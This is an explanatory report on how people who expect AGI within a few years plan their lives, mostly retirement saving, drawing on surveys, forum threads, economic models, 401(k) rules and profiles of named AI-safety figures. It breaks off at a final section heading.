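# Do people who expect AGI within a few years plan their own lives differently?

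## The belief, the decisions and the kinds of evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. Some people expect it within a few years, and many of them also expect it to end human life, scarcity or paid work. Anyone who expects one of these outcomes has reason to reconsider decisions whose benefits come decades later, such as paying into a pension, having a child, giving up smoking or spending ten years training as a specialist. There is only limited evidence on whether people who expect AGI soon actually live differently.

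Around the start of 2023, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, asked readers how the prospect of earlier AGI had affected them. One reader had opted out of workplace pension schemes. Another had seen the expected date move about twenty years closer in a few months, and compared this to a terminal diagnosis. That reader had sought counselling, moved into AI work and started spending more freely, but was still saving for retirement.

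### Timelines

People in this field call their expectation about when AGI will arrive a timeline. Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over dates, but people usually summarize it by its median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. In this report, a very short timeline has a median at most about five years away, which at the end of 2026 means about 2031 or earlier. Some writers prefer to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because that term is defined by effects, a system could count as AGI for some years before it was transformative.

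A median forecast doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 10 percent chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2027 and a 90 percent chance by 2195. Someone with a range that wide has to plan for both a very short future and a full-length one.

People's AGI timelines also change faster than most life plans can. A pension contribution locks money away for thirty or forty years, but the opinion it was based on may change within months. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, recounts how the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

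### How common very short timelines are

The standard figures for when AI researchers at large expect AGI are three years old and out of date. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, reports that the answer had been 2060 a year earlier. The 2023 survey also put the full automation of all occupations at 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so most of that gap of almost seventy years must come from the wording of the questions, which still affects forecasts today.

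The most careful recent figures on when AGI will arrive come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry figures between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute set a demanding standard for AGI: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. It then asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert thought this 80 percent likely to happen before 2100. Assuming it did happen, the median expert gave a one in four chance by 2039 and an even chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave an even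 chance by 2047.

These dates are probably too late. A majority of experts might take years to agree that AGI had arrived, and this panel seems to have underestimated the pace of progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed four times in five on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Still, the panel's median date is 2050, which would have to be very wrong for the panel's considered view to be that AGI is only a few years away.

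People who work on preventing catastrophe from AI expect AGI sooner, though perhaps not as soon as their reputation suggests. In February 2026 the organisers of a small meeting for leaders in that field polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers made public. Their median date for AGI was 2033. Only 22 percent thought AGI at least as likely as not by 2030, and 73 percent thought so by 2035. The poll defined AGI as the ability to automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual jobs such as plumbing and hairdressing. Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for desk work alone (one to three years earlier, by one estimate). Under the definition of AGI given earlier in this report, the share with very short timelines was therefore probably well over a fifth, though it may not have been a majority.

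Self-selected forecasters go further. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the people who entered its 2025 forecasting exercise had a median forecast of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI, a research group that scored the exercise, found that entrants who expected such AI by 2030 had predicted the year's events about as well as the rest. The AI Futures Project's own forecast is among the earlier ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November 2026 update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

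The belief has also spread beyond professional and amateur AI forecasters. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, one of the survey's researchers says that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years. The respondents were officials, officers and defence specialists, but not a representative sample of them, since 93 percent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. In July 2026, 1,386 staff at the leading AI companies came close to saying the same in public when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The statement gives no date for AGI, and nobody knows how many of the signatories have one in mind.

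Estimates of extinction risk follow the same pattern, with even wider gaps between groups. The 2023 survey asked researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 who received that wording, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, which implies that a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those figures with answers to a nearly identical question from people who chose to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the talk, the audience's mean was 50.5 percent, about ten times the researchers' median. Most of the difference comes from who chose to attend, though some may reflect the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

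The researchers' own number has its critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited to take the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them presupposed the existential-risk point of view. Academics at University College London asked more than 4,200 AI researchers broader questions in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9 percent saw more risks than benefits. Only 3 percent named an existential risk when asked for their single greatest worry about AI. Researchers may have become more worried since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers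 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though a person could want that with almost any AGI timeline.

At the February 2026 meeting, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, with individual answers from 5 to 95 percent. The 2100 cutoff matters a lot for personal planning, because if a catastrophe came in 2090, people would already have spent most of today's pensions.

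### Extinction, abundance and disruption

People with short timelines expect extinction (AI kills everyone), abundance (AI makes everyone rich and healthy), disruption (AI takes people's jobs while money still matters), or some mixture of the three.

Of the outcomes people expect from AGI, only extinction would shorten their lives. If everyone dies in 2032, nobody benefits from a retirement account that opens in 2060 or from a careful diet that would have prevented a heart attack in 2055. Abundance would also make savings pointless, but savers would still be alive, possibly for much longer than before, and those who expect rapid medical progress have an unusually good reason to stay alive and healthy until it arrives. Disruption strengthens the case for saving, because people would lose their wages, still owe rent and have to live on what they already own. So if two people both expect AGI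 in 2030, one can rationally spend their pay while the other rationally saves it. Knowing the date they expect is of little use without also knowing what each thinks AGI will do and how sure they are of it.

Most believers are not sure what will happen. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. That still leaves about an even chance of a future in which his savings might matter.

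The clearest example of this reasoning comes from a newly qualified doctor in India, who wrote in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a discussion on LessWrong, a site where AI risk is a common topic. The doctor thought they would probably die before turning 50. They expected AGI was "either going to fix everything or kill us all", and thought personal preparation would make no difference in either case. The doctor therefore planned for a slower scenario, a long period of mass unemployment before AGI fully arrived, despite thinking it less likely than not. They prepared by saving money, trying to emigrate to a country rich enough to support its unemployed citizens, and avoiding any specialism that takes more than ten years to enter. The savings alone would not reveal the doctor's forecast.

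Others in the same discussion drew conflicting conclusions from similar premises. One dismissed both retirement planning and cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of later revival) because they expected everyone to be dead soon. Another said there was a decent argument that cryonics matters more now. They didn't explain when asked, but the argument is presumably that a benevolent superintelligence could soon revive the people who had been frozen.

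### What the evidence consists of

The evidence on how believers live comes from public statements by named people, interviews with journalists, replies in forum threads, and surveys or market data.

Public statements are good evidence of what particular people say they believe. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects several from the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if governments and companies did nothing to regulate or slow the technology. These estimates came out after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that the technology's own developers "earnestly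 believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers play down their fear to the press, while others suspect the industry of exaggerating it. Either way, an estimate of the risk to everyone doesn't show how the person who gave it plans their own life. Coxon did act by resigning, but people who expect long lives also leave employers they think irresponsible.

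Interviews can reveal more about private life because a reporter can ask about it. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told one reporter that he puts nothing into his retirement account. But reporters have much more reason to print that answer than one from a colleague who contributes the usual amount every month. Surveys and market data cover people who would never be interviewed or post on a forum, but no survey has yet asked the same people about both their AGI timelines and their household decisions.

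Most of the detail comes from forum threads, mainly one on the Effective Altruism Forum and one on LessWrong. Both are old for this subject, and nobody in them was reacting to the AI of 2026. Someone on LessWrong writes of 2022 as the present, and a late commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asks whether the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 had changed anything for people.

Most of them also weren't describing very short timelines. The person who started the LessWrong thread asked what a purely selfish person should do if transformative AI was about twenty years away. Those who gave figures in reply mostly said five to ten years, or a decent chance of being dead in ten. Any changes they made were responses to a weaker belief than many people hold now, so the threads could understate how a five-year timeline affects a person.

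A larger problem works in the opposite direction. Both threads asked how timelines had affected people, so someone whose life had carried on as before had little reason to reply. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 believers read such a question and 50 of them have changed something important. If half of those 50 reply, but only 1 percent of the other 950 do, the thread will contain 25 accounts of change and nine or ten of no change. A reader would conclude that about 70 percent of believers had changed something important, when the true figure was 5 percent. Nobody knows the real reply rates, so nobody can correct for them, and counting replies is nearly worthless as a measure of how common any behaviour is.

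A few people did write in to say that little had changed. One parent constantly thought about which careers would still exist for their two young daughters, but mostly did nothing about it. Another, asked how AGI timelines affected their life, began with "Probably not as much as it should."

The changes that people did report are hard to attribute to AI alone. A former early-retirement enthusiast now spent more, but had also taken time off during the pandemic and found that not working was no fun. Another person had stopped worrying about Covid because a shorter future made life less valuable, but conceded that the newer variants were milder anyway. Still, people in the threads had nothing to sell and often gave their reasons candidly. Some also described changes they had planned but not yet made. One recluse wrote that the thought of not reaching forty had prompted plans to leave home and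 have some real experiences, but admitted to not having started. After another reader's prompting, the same person reported back from a friend's organic farm.

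## What a short horizon implies for saving

Economists usually explain saving with the life-cycle model, in which people spread their spending over the years they expect to live. Someone who will earn a wage for 35 years and then live another 20 without one saves while working, because being destitute in retirement would be much worse than spending slightly less before it. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, applies the same reasoning to AI. People who expect to be much richer later want to spend some of that wealth now, and people who expect to die want to spend what they have, so both save less. How much less depends on how sure they are and how badly they would cope if they were wrong.

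### Saving for a retirement that may not come

Suppose a person works for W years on a steady wage and then lives for D years on savings. The savings earn no interest, and the person has no other reason to prefer spending sooner. With probability p the ordinary future arrives, in which the person grows old and needs the money. Otherwise AI has killed everyone or made everyone rich, and the money makes no difference. If c is yearly spending during working life and r is yearly spending in retirement, the person should choose them to maximise

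W·u(c) + p·D·u(r)

where u is the satisfaction that a year's spending brings. Saving one more dollar costs u′(c), the satisfaction from the last dollar spent in a working year. It brings u′(r) in retirement, but only with probability p. The person should save more if p·u′(r) is larger than u′(c) and less if it is smaller, so the best plan makes the two equal.

Economists commonly assume that u′(c) = c^(−γ), where γ (gamma) measures how much a person dislikes low spending. When γ is 1, halving someone's spending doubles the value to them of an extra dollar. When γ is 2, it quadruples that value. The condition for the best plan becomes c^(−γ) = p·r^(−γ), which rearranges to r = p^(1/γ)·c. Spending over the whole life, W·c + D·r, has to equal lifetime income, and D·r is the part that comes out of savings. The share of lifetime income saved is therefore

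D·p^(1/γ) / (W + D·p^(1/γ))

With 35 years of work and 20 of retirement, this gives the following saving rates.

| Chance of the ordinary future (p) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 22% | 29% | 32% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| 5% | 3% | 11% | 21% |

The saving rates in the top row are higher than most people's because the example leaves out interest and state pensions. The fall from row to row is more informative. Someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance their savings will be useless should still save 10 percent of their income if γ is 1, and 20 percent if γ is 2. The more a person dreads poverty, the more they treat saving as insurance against an outcome they don't expect.

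*Rational retirement plans*, a post on LessWrong, gives much more drastic advice, which is that people in their twenties to forties should plan only for the next 20 years. Its reasoning is that superintelligence will probably arrive by then, and will either kill everyone or make goods so cheap that a dollar a month might buy everything a person needs. But even if this is probable, it doesn't justify saving nothing. One reader replied that reaching retirement age with no savings is bad enough to be worth some insurance, and that short timelines justify saving less, though probably not stopping altogether. Another pointed out that people can spend their savings before retirement, for example in ten years, if circumstances change.

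### When saving nothing makes sense

The formula never gives a saving rate of zero while p is above zero, partly because the example assumes that a retired person with no savings has nothing to live on, which makes the first dollar saved infinitely valuable. Real people may have a state pension, a house or children who would help. If some guaranteed income will cover part of retirement, saving nothing becomes the best plan once that income reaches p^(1/γ) of the wage. For a person who gives the ordinary future a 20 percent chance, the threshold is 20 percent of the wage if γ is 1 and 45 percent if γ is 2. A strong believer with a decent state pension could therefore reasonably stop saving for retirement.

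Someone with a very short timeline also expects to find out soon which future they are in, whereas the person in the example works for 35 years without learning this. Suppose they save nothing for five years and the world is still ordinary at the end. They then have 30 working years to pay for 20 years of retirement, so they must save 40 percent of their income instead of 36 percent. For the rest of their life they can spend 60 cents per dollar earned instead of 64, but they had five years of spending everything they earned. A person with γ = 2 who gave the ordinary future a 20 percent chance, and was certain to know within five years, would do best to save nothing until they knew.

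Very few people are in that position. Many forecasts with early medians have long tails, so five uneventful years would not settle when AGI will arrive. The person might then have a new five-year timeline and a reason to wait again. After 15 years of waiting, they would have to save half their income. Interest also makes delay more expensive. At 5 percent a year above inflation, the first five of 35 equal yearly contributions produce about 26 percent of the final sum, compared with 14 percent without interest.

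### Saving in proportion

In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, Denkenberger (2025) suggests a rule of thumb that doesn't require estimating γ. A person estimates the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and multiplies their normal saving rate by it. With a normal rate of 36 percent, someone who put that chance at 50 percent would save 18 percent, and someone who put it at 20 percent would save about 7 percent. Both figures are below those in the table, even for γ = 1. Denkenberger likewise writes that his initial calculations pointed to saving somewhat more than the rule indicates.

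The larger problem is that the proportional rule uses the chance that transformative AI won't arrive before retirement. The chance that savings will matter is higher, because people could still need money after such AI arrives. Suppose a 30-year-old sees a 15 percent chance of reaching retirement without transformative AI, and a 30 percent chance that, if it does arrive, savings will still determine how well they live in old age. The chance that their savings will matter is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30, or about 40 percent. Under the proportional rule, which uses only the 15 percent, they would save about 5 percent of their income. Under the life-cycle formula with the 40 percent, they would save 19 percent if γ is 1 and 27 percent if γ is 2.

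Denkenberger says some savings make sense because transformative AI might come without a universal basic income, or with one too small to live on comfortably. He also makes exceptions for people who expect to lose their jobs to automation soon and for those whose employers contribute generously to their savings. These exceptions probably cover a large share of the people who would consult the rule.

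### Planning for the futures where savings matter

Jeff Kaufman, who works on early warning of engineered pandemics, says in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) that AI might go very badly and leave long-term savings mostly useless, or go very well and leave his family with no need of them. It might also turn out not to be that big a deal, and only then would the savings give his family a better life.

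People deciding how much to save should allow for the chance that AI will be a big deal, even though saving benefits them only in the ordinary future, where it isn't. Saving reduces what they can spend this year whatever happens later. A person with γ = 1 who gives the ordinary future an even chance should save 22 percent of their income. If they planned as though that future were certain, they would save 36 percent and give up too much now.

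The reasoning does work for decisions that cost nothing today. A saver choosing between two otherwise identical pension funds should pick the one with lower fees, even if they think there is only a 5 percent chance of ever drawing the pension, because the choice makes no difference if they never draw it.

Kaufman no longer uses the argument to defend saving for retirement. In 2024 he thought that even people with extreme expectations were likely enough to want money in old age that they should plan for it. By 2026 he saw the chance of a basically normal world "getting pretty small", and concluded that he and his wife should stop their retirement contributions and donate more. He thinks the next few years are critical for preventing an AI disaster, which makes money more valuable now. In the life-cycle formula, valuing a present dollar at five times its usual worth has the same effect as dividing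 p by five. A person with γ = 1 and an even chance of the ordinary future would then save 5 percent of their income instead of 22 percent. If the couple turn out to be wrong, they would still have about $1 million in savings after paying off their house. A 25-year-old with no savings would take a bigger risk by doing the same.

The weakest part of the argument is that it considers only disaster and plenty. In his predictions for 2028, Kaufman gave about a 55 percent chance that the world would have changed substantially, mostly because of AI. He split that into 10 percent for futures in which he would not be around to write a follow-up, 10 percent for really good ones, and 35 percent for "weird" ones in which people are alive but things aren't clearly good. He told readers not to put much weight on the numbers, but almost two-thirds of that 55 percent went to futures that were neither disaster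 nor plenty.

The main dispute is then whether savings help in a weird future. Kaufman thinks the largest risk to his plan is a quite bad future short of extinction, but he has trouble seeing how moderately higher savings would make much difference there. He may well be right about a household that already has $1 million. But for a household deciding whether to build up six months' rent, that money could provide enough time to find other work or move somewhere cheaper.

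### Reasons to save more

Disruption is the weird future in which savings matter most. The life-cycle formula covers this case if W is the number of years until AI takes the person's job and D is the number of years they live afterwards. A person certain of five more years of wages and then 50 years without any would save 91 percent of their income.

The saving rate stays high even when disruption is unlikely. Suppose the same person sees an 80 percent chance that AI will make savings useless within five years, through extinction or abundance, and only a 20 percent chance of disruption. With γ = 1, they should still save two-thirds of their income, because a 20 percent chance of fifty years without wages carries the same weight as ten certain years, twice that of the five working years. This result depends heavily on the person having no other support. If the state would pay unemployed people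 at least 20 percent of their old wage, this person should save nothing. People who expect disruption therefore have to forecast welfare policy as well as technology to decide how much to save.

Money might also matter in the period before abundance reaches everyone. A reader replying to *Rational retirement plans* imagined a company that uses superintelligence to cure most diseases and ageing, but at first can treat only a few patients. It would give priority to the sickest and the richest. The reader didn't know whether this period would last one year or 20, but savings could be worth more to someone who was ill then than at any other point in their life.

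AI could also fall short of expectations. Advisor Perspectives (2026), replying to Elon Musk's view that people need not save for retirement, describes a future in which the data centres never pay off. The stock market falls and takes years to recover, while the government collects less tax and struggles to meet its existing promises to retired people. This future is poorer than the one most savers plan for, and they would need larger savings to get through it.

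### Competing for control of AI

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, adds a competitive reason to save. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which households earn wages, own capital and know that transformative AI might arrive in any given year. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 percent a year to 30 percent, and AI takes over all human work. The total amount of labour in the economy stays the same, but the wages for it now go to whoever controls the AI. Each household receives a permanent share of this AI labour, which depends on its wealth on the day of arrival:

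share of AI labour ∝ (household's wealth / average wealth)^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more AI labour. At very high values, the richest households get almost all of it.

When λ is above zero, a dollar of capital earns its ordinary return plus a chance of a slightly larger share of all the wages that AI will ever earn. The value of that chance is the probability that AI arrives in the coming year, times λ, times the discounted value of those future wages, divided by the household's capital. With 30 percent growth, the future wages are very large.

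The effect on saving is just as large. With λ = 1, households initially save around 80 percent of economic output. With λ = 0, they save less than they would have without AI, and for the first 5 to 12 years they run down their capital to spend more than the economy produces. Maresca sets γ at 1 and uses the same forecasts of when AI will arrive in both cases, so the entire difference comes from whether wealth buys control of AI.

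This extra saving gains the households nothing relative to one another. Maresca assumes that they start with equal wealth and share the same beliefs, so they all save the same amount and end up with the same share of AI labour as if none had saved more. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Today, however, most people aren't saving to compete for AI labour, so someone who expects AGI soon and saves more would gain a larger share.

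Maresca calls the 80 percent figure extreme and expects that real-world frictions would lower it. A more serious objection is that his households compete for a fixed supply of AI labour, so one household's gain is another's loss. In reality, savings help to pay for data centres, which add to the supply. Extra saving would then bring AI sooner or provide more of it, rather than being the collective waste that the prisoner's dilemma suggests. Maresca acknowledges that AI labour could build up through investment, as machinery does, but leaves that version to later research.

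The model starts everyone with equal wealth, which hides another difficulty. If λ were 4, a household with a tenth of the average wealth would get at most one ten-thousandth of the average share of AI labour. Doubling its savings would raise that to 16 ten-thousandths, which is still tiny. Small savers therefore have good reason to compete only if shares are roughly proportional to wealth, since saving more gains them little if wealth has no effect or an overwhelming one. The model also leaves out extinction, and any chance of that reduces the value of a share in the AI economy. The 80 percent figure is almost useless as evidence about how much a particular person should save, but Maresca shows that a believer's best saving rate can range from below zero to very high depending on the political question of who will own AI.

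Ordinary savers might not be able to buy the assets that matter most, however rich they become. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models households that can buy shares in listed AI companies but not founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. In his main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so that household consumes 25 percent less. Listed AI shares pay out more in that event, so they partly insure the household against it. The possibility of extinction weakens the motive to hold them, since nobody would be alive to receive the payout.

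Chen, who works at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper from his outline. His preface says that one proposition, about the incentive to block AI development, is wrong as written, but the error doesn't affect the basic point about insurance. That point concerns what savers should own more than how much they should save, and the insurance may already be expensive. In the model, with a 1 percent chance of such an advance, AI shares cost roughly twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. They would also do badly if AI disappointed, which is when someone who had expected AGI would need an ordinary pension.

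### Getting money out of a 401(k)

For many Americans, the practical decision is whether to pay into a 401(k), a workplace retirement account with tax advantages. The employer's contribution can outweigh the penalty for withdrawing money early, which weakens a common objection from people who expect AGI soon, that the money is locked away until they are old. Suppose an employee pays in $1,000 and the employer adds $500. If the employee withdraws the $1,500 before age 59½, a 10 percent additional tax takes $150, and income tax at 22 percent takes another $330, leaving $1,020. Had the employee taken the $1,000 as pay, the same income tax rate would have left $780.

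At that tax rate, any match above about 15 cents on the dollar covers the penalty, and most matches are far larger. PLANADVISER, a trade publication, reports that employers promised an average match of 4.7 percent of pay in 2025, while employee contributions averaged 7.6 percent. An employee who turns down a match is in effect taking a pay cut, as one reply to *Rational retirement plans* put it.

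The calculation holds only if the employee has earned the right to keep the match. According to an *Issue Snapshot* from the IRS, the US tax authority, employees always own their own contributions, but many plans can take back some or all of the match from people who leave early. A plan may make employees wait three years to own any of the match, or give them ownership in stages over six years. Under the slowest permitted staged schedule, someone who left after two years would keep only $100 of the $500 match. After the penalty and 22 percent income tax, they would have $748, slightly less than the $780 from taking the pay. If they left after three years, they would have $816.

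Believers who want to spend the money while staying in their jobs face a bigger obstacle. According to the IRS's *401(k) resource guide*, employees generally can't withdraw their own contributions before 59½ unless they leave the employer, become disabled or suffer financial hardship. Hardship means an immediate and heavy need, such as medical bills, the next year's tuition or the threat of eviction, and generally excludes purchases such as a boat. Expecting the world to end presumably doesn't qualify either. The rules are looser for the employer's match, which a plan may pay out at any age set in its terms, though the IRS notes that plans don't have to allow every withdrawal the law permits.

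People use hardship withdrawals for small emergencies. Vanguard (2026), which runs many of these plans, found that 6 percent of participants who were allowed to make one did so in 2025, and that the median amount was $1,900. Some plans also lend employees up to half of the balance they have a right to keep, to a maximum of $50,000. They pay no tax on the loan but normally have to repay it within five years, in instalments at least every quarter.

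The law waives the 10 percent tax in some cases, but few of them suit a healthy person with a short timeline. The IRS lists an exception for terminally ill employees, but a physician has to certify the illness. Another exception covers one emergency withdrawal of up to $1,000 a year, though plans don't have to offer it, according to IRAHelp's *What Are the Rules for 401(k) In-Service Withdrawals?* People who have left their employer can avoid the tax by taking roughly equal payments based on their life expectancy, but the payments must continue for five years or until the person reaches 59½, whichever is longer, so someone who started at 35 would have to continue for more than 24 years. Buying a home doesn't remove the tax on a 401(k) withdrawal either. The Trump administration considered letting people use the accounts for down payments, but Fortune (2026) reports that Trump then said he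 wasn't "a huge fan" of the idea.

Kaufman (2024), in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, argues that money in retirement accounts is less restricted than it sounds. His main example is the Roth 401(k), in which employees pay income tax on contributions up front and no tax on the growth if they wait until retirement to withdraw it. They can move the account into a Roth IRA, an individual version, and then withdraw their original contributions without tax or penalty. Some ways of withdrawing money require the employee to get the employer's permission or leave the company, and he doesn't recommend the accounts for money a person expects to need soon.

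Kaufman also lists legal protections that would be useful in a disrupted economy. Creditors can't take roughly the first $1.5 million of retirement savings in a bankruptcy, and means tests for benefits generally ignore retirement accounts but count ordinary savings. A worker who lost their job to AI might therefore qualify for help without first spending their retirement savings. A lower tax rate after losing a job can also offset the early-withdrawal penalty. Someone who contributed $1,000 when their income tax rate was 24 percent, and withdrew it in a jobless year when their rate was 12 percent, would keep $780 after tax and the penalty, compared with $760 if they had taken the money as pay.

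Kaufman drafted a blog post giving this advice but didn't publish it. He later gave the advice in a comment on *no one in my org puts money in their pension*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he said he had tried to connect the chance of needing money in different futures to the penalties for early withdrawal, and had found it tricky. A rough calculation is possible for someone who has already decided to save $1,000 and is only choosing between an ordinary account and a retirement account with an early-withdrawal penalty. Futures in which savings are useless don't affect the choice, because neither account helps in them. Without an employer match, and with income tax at 22 percent, withdrawing the money early costs about 13 percent of what the person would otherwise have kept. If untaxed growth would make the retirement account worth 20 percent more in old age, it is the better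 choice when the person's chance of needing the money in old age is more than about two-thirds of their chance of needing it early. Someone who sees a 30 percent chance of needing the money soon after losing their job to AI, and a 5 percent chance of needing it in old age, would do better to keep unmatched savings in an ordinary account or a Roth IRA.

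## Retirement saving: who has stopped and who has not

Several prominent people in AI safety pay nothing into a retirement account and give AI as the reason, or part of the reason. But each case has other possible explanations, and some stopped long before AGI seemed only a few years away. People on the forums describe a much wider range of responses, from opting out of a pension to saving more than before.

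### Prominent people who have stopped

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said on a podcast in October 2026, "I do not save for retirement right now." He still had a 401(k) from his time as an engineer at Google, but hadn't paid into it for a decade. The host asked whether he saw more than a 50 percent chance that humans would be gone in ten years, and he did, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

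That forecast would justify saving very little, but it dates from 2026, and Soares's contributions ended about ten years earlier. He left Google in 2014 to join MIRI, a nonprofit. Employees can't keep contributing to a former employer's 401(k), so leaving would have ended those contributions whatever he believed about AI. Nonprofit pay also usually leaves less to save. Concern about AI may explain why he didn't resume contributions elsewhere. It may also explain the career change, since he presumably joined MIRI because he was already worried.

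Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had a different reason for not paying into his 401(k). He was in his late twenties when he spoke to a reporter for Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023). He thought the chance of catastrophe over the longer term was substantial, and wanted money he could reach in an armed conflict or some other disaster, so he had not concluded that money would be useless. He may have been saving as much as anyone his age, only outside an account that penalises early withdrawals.

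Both men spoke to The Atlantic in the summer of 2025. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) describes a growing fatalism among people who fear extinction, and quotes Soares as saying "We've run out of time" to build adequate safeguards. However, neither man made his decision about his 401(k) that year.

Daniel Kokotajlo stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28, according to *Bracing for all-powerful AI* (Price, 2025), a Business Insider article about how people in tech were preparing. By 2025 he had a good deal of money, much of it from equity, and planned to spend it down year by year. His wealth makes that plan much safer, because he could change his mind after several years and still have something left. But the equity presumably came from OpenAI, which he didn't join until 2022, so it can't be why he stopped saving in 2020.

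Kokotajlo didn't have a very short timeline when he stopped, either. When he joined OpenAI, his median date for AGI was 2029, seven years away. By early 2024 his forecast had shortened a lot. In an online discussion he gave a 15 percent chance of AGI in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, with smaller chances for later years. His rough figures left about 22 percent for dates after 2035, and he won't turn 59½ until the early 2050s. These figures imply a small but not negligible chance that he will ever need a pension.

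He also wrote in that discussion that if AGI came within three years, he would donate large chunks of his money beforehand, some to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, and some to efforts to make AGI go better. Anyone who saw only his falling bank balance couldn't tell whether he expected to die or thought donations were urgent.

His plan doesn't seem to depend much on exactly when superintelligence arrives. In August 2025 he told Wong that he expected it somewhat later than before, yet in the Business Insider article he was still planning to run his money down. The two aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a short delay makes little difference to someone who can't draw a pension for another 25 years.

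Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in March 2025 that he had cancelled his 401(k) contribution. He found it hard to imagine leaving the money in the account until he was 60, when everything would look so different. He also disliked being unable to choose specific investments. He had already paid in for a few years and thought he might restart. His job may have made the decision easier, since AI companies commonly pay researchers partly in shares.

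Patel and another AI researcher, Sholto Douglas, answered the same question. Patel had never looked into a Roth IRA, but neither have many people in their twenties who give AI no thought. Douglas hadn't really changed anything. He worked all the time, and supposed he would have been just as intense in any other career. All three took fast AGI timelines seriously enough to discuss preparing for them, but only Bricken had given up a form of saving.

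Expectations about AI can also affect saving for college. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon told Marketplace in 2023 that they had no college savings plan for their children, then aged eight and six. They expected AI to be smarter than most humans, and Sharon didn't think the children would go to college. The couple were taking an extra, very expensive holiday instead. Their reasoning assumes only that degrees will lose their value, not that AI will bring extinction or abundance. But if jobs disappear too, the children might need the money for something else.

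Price also interviewed Aella, a sex researcher and sex worker with a large online following, who feared that AI would kill everyone and was gradually spending her savings. Kokotajlo told Price that many other AI researchers were doing the same as he was. This is hearsay, and people tend to know others who think as they do, but it is one of the few indications of how common the practice might be in the field.

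Many people who never think about AI don't save much either. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 percent of American adults had an emergency fund covering three months of expenses, and fewer than half said they could pay a $2,000 bill from savings. AI researchers earn far more than most of those people, so the useful comparison would be with other well-paid technical staff of the same age. Without that comparison, a believer's empty retirement account is weak evidence that expecting AGI changed how they save. A decision to cancel existing contributions, like Bricken's, is somewhat better evidence.

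### The office where nobody paid extra

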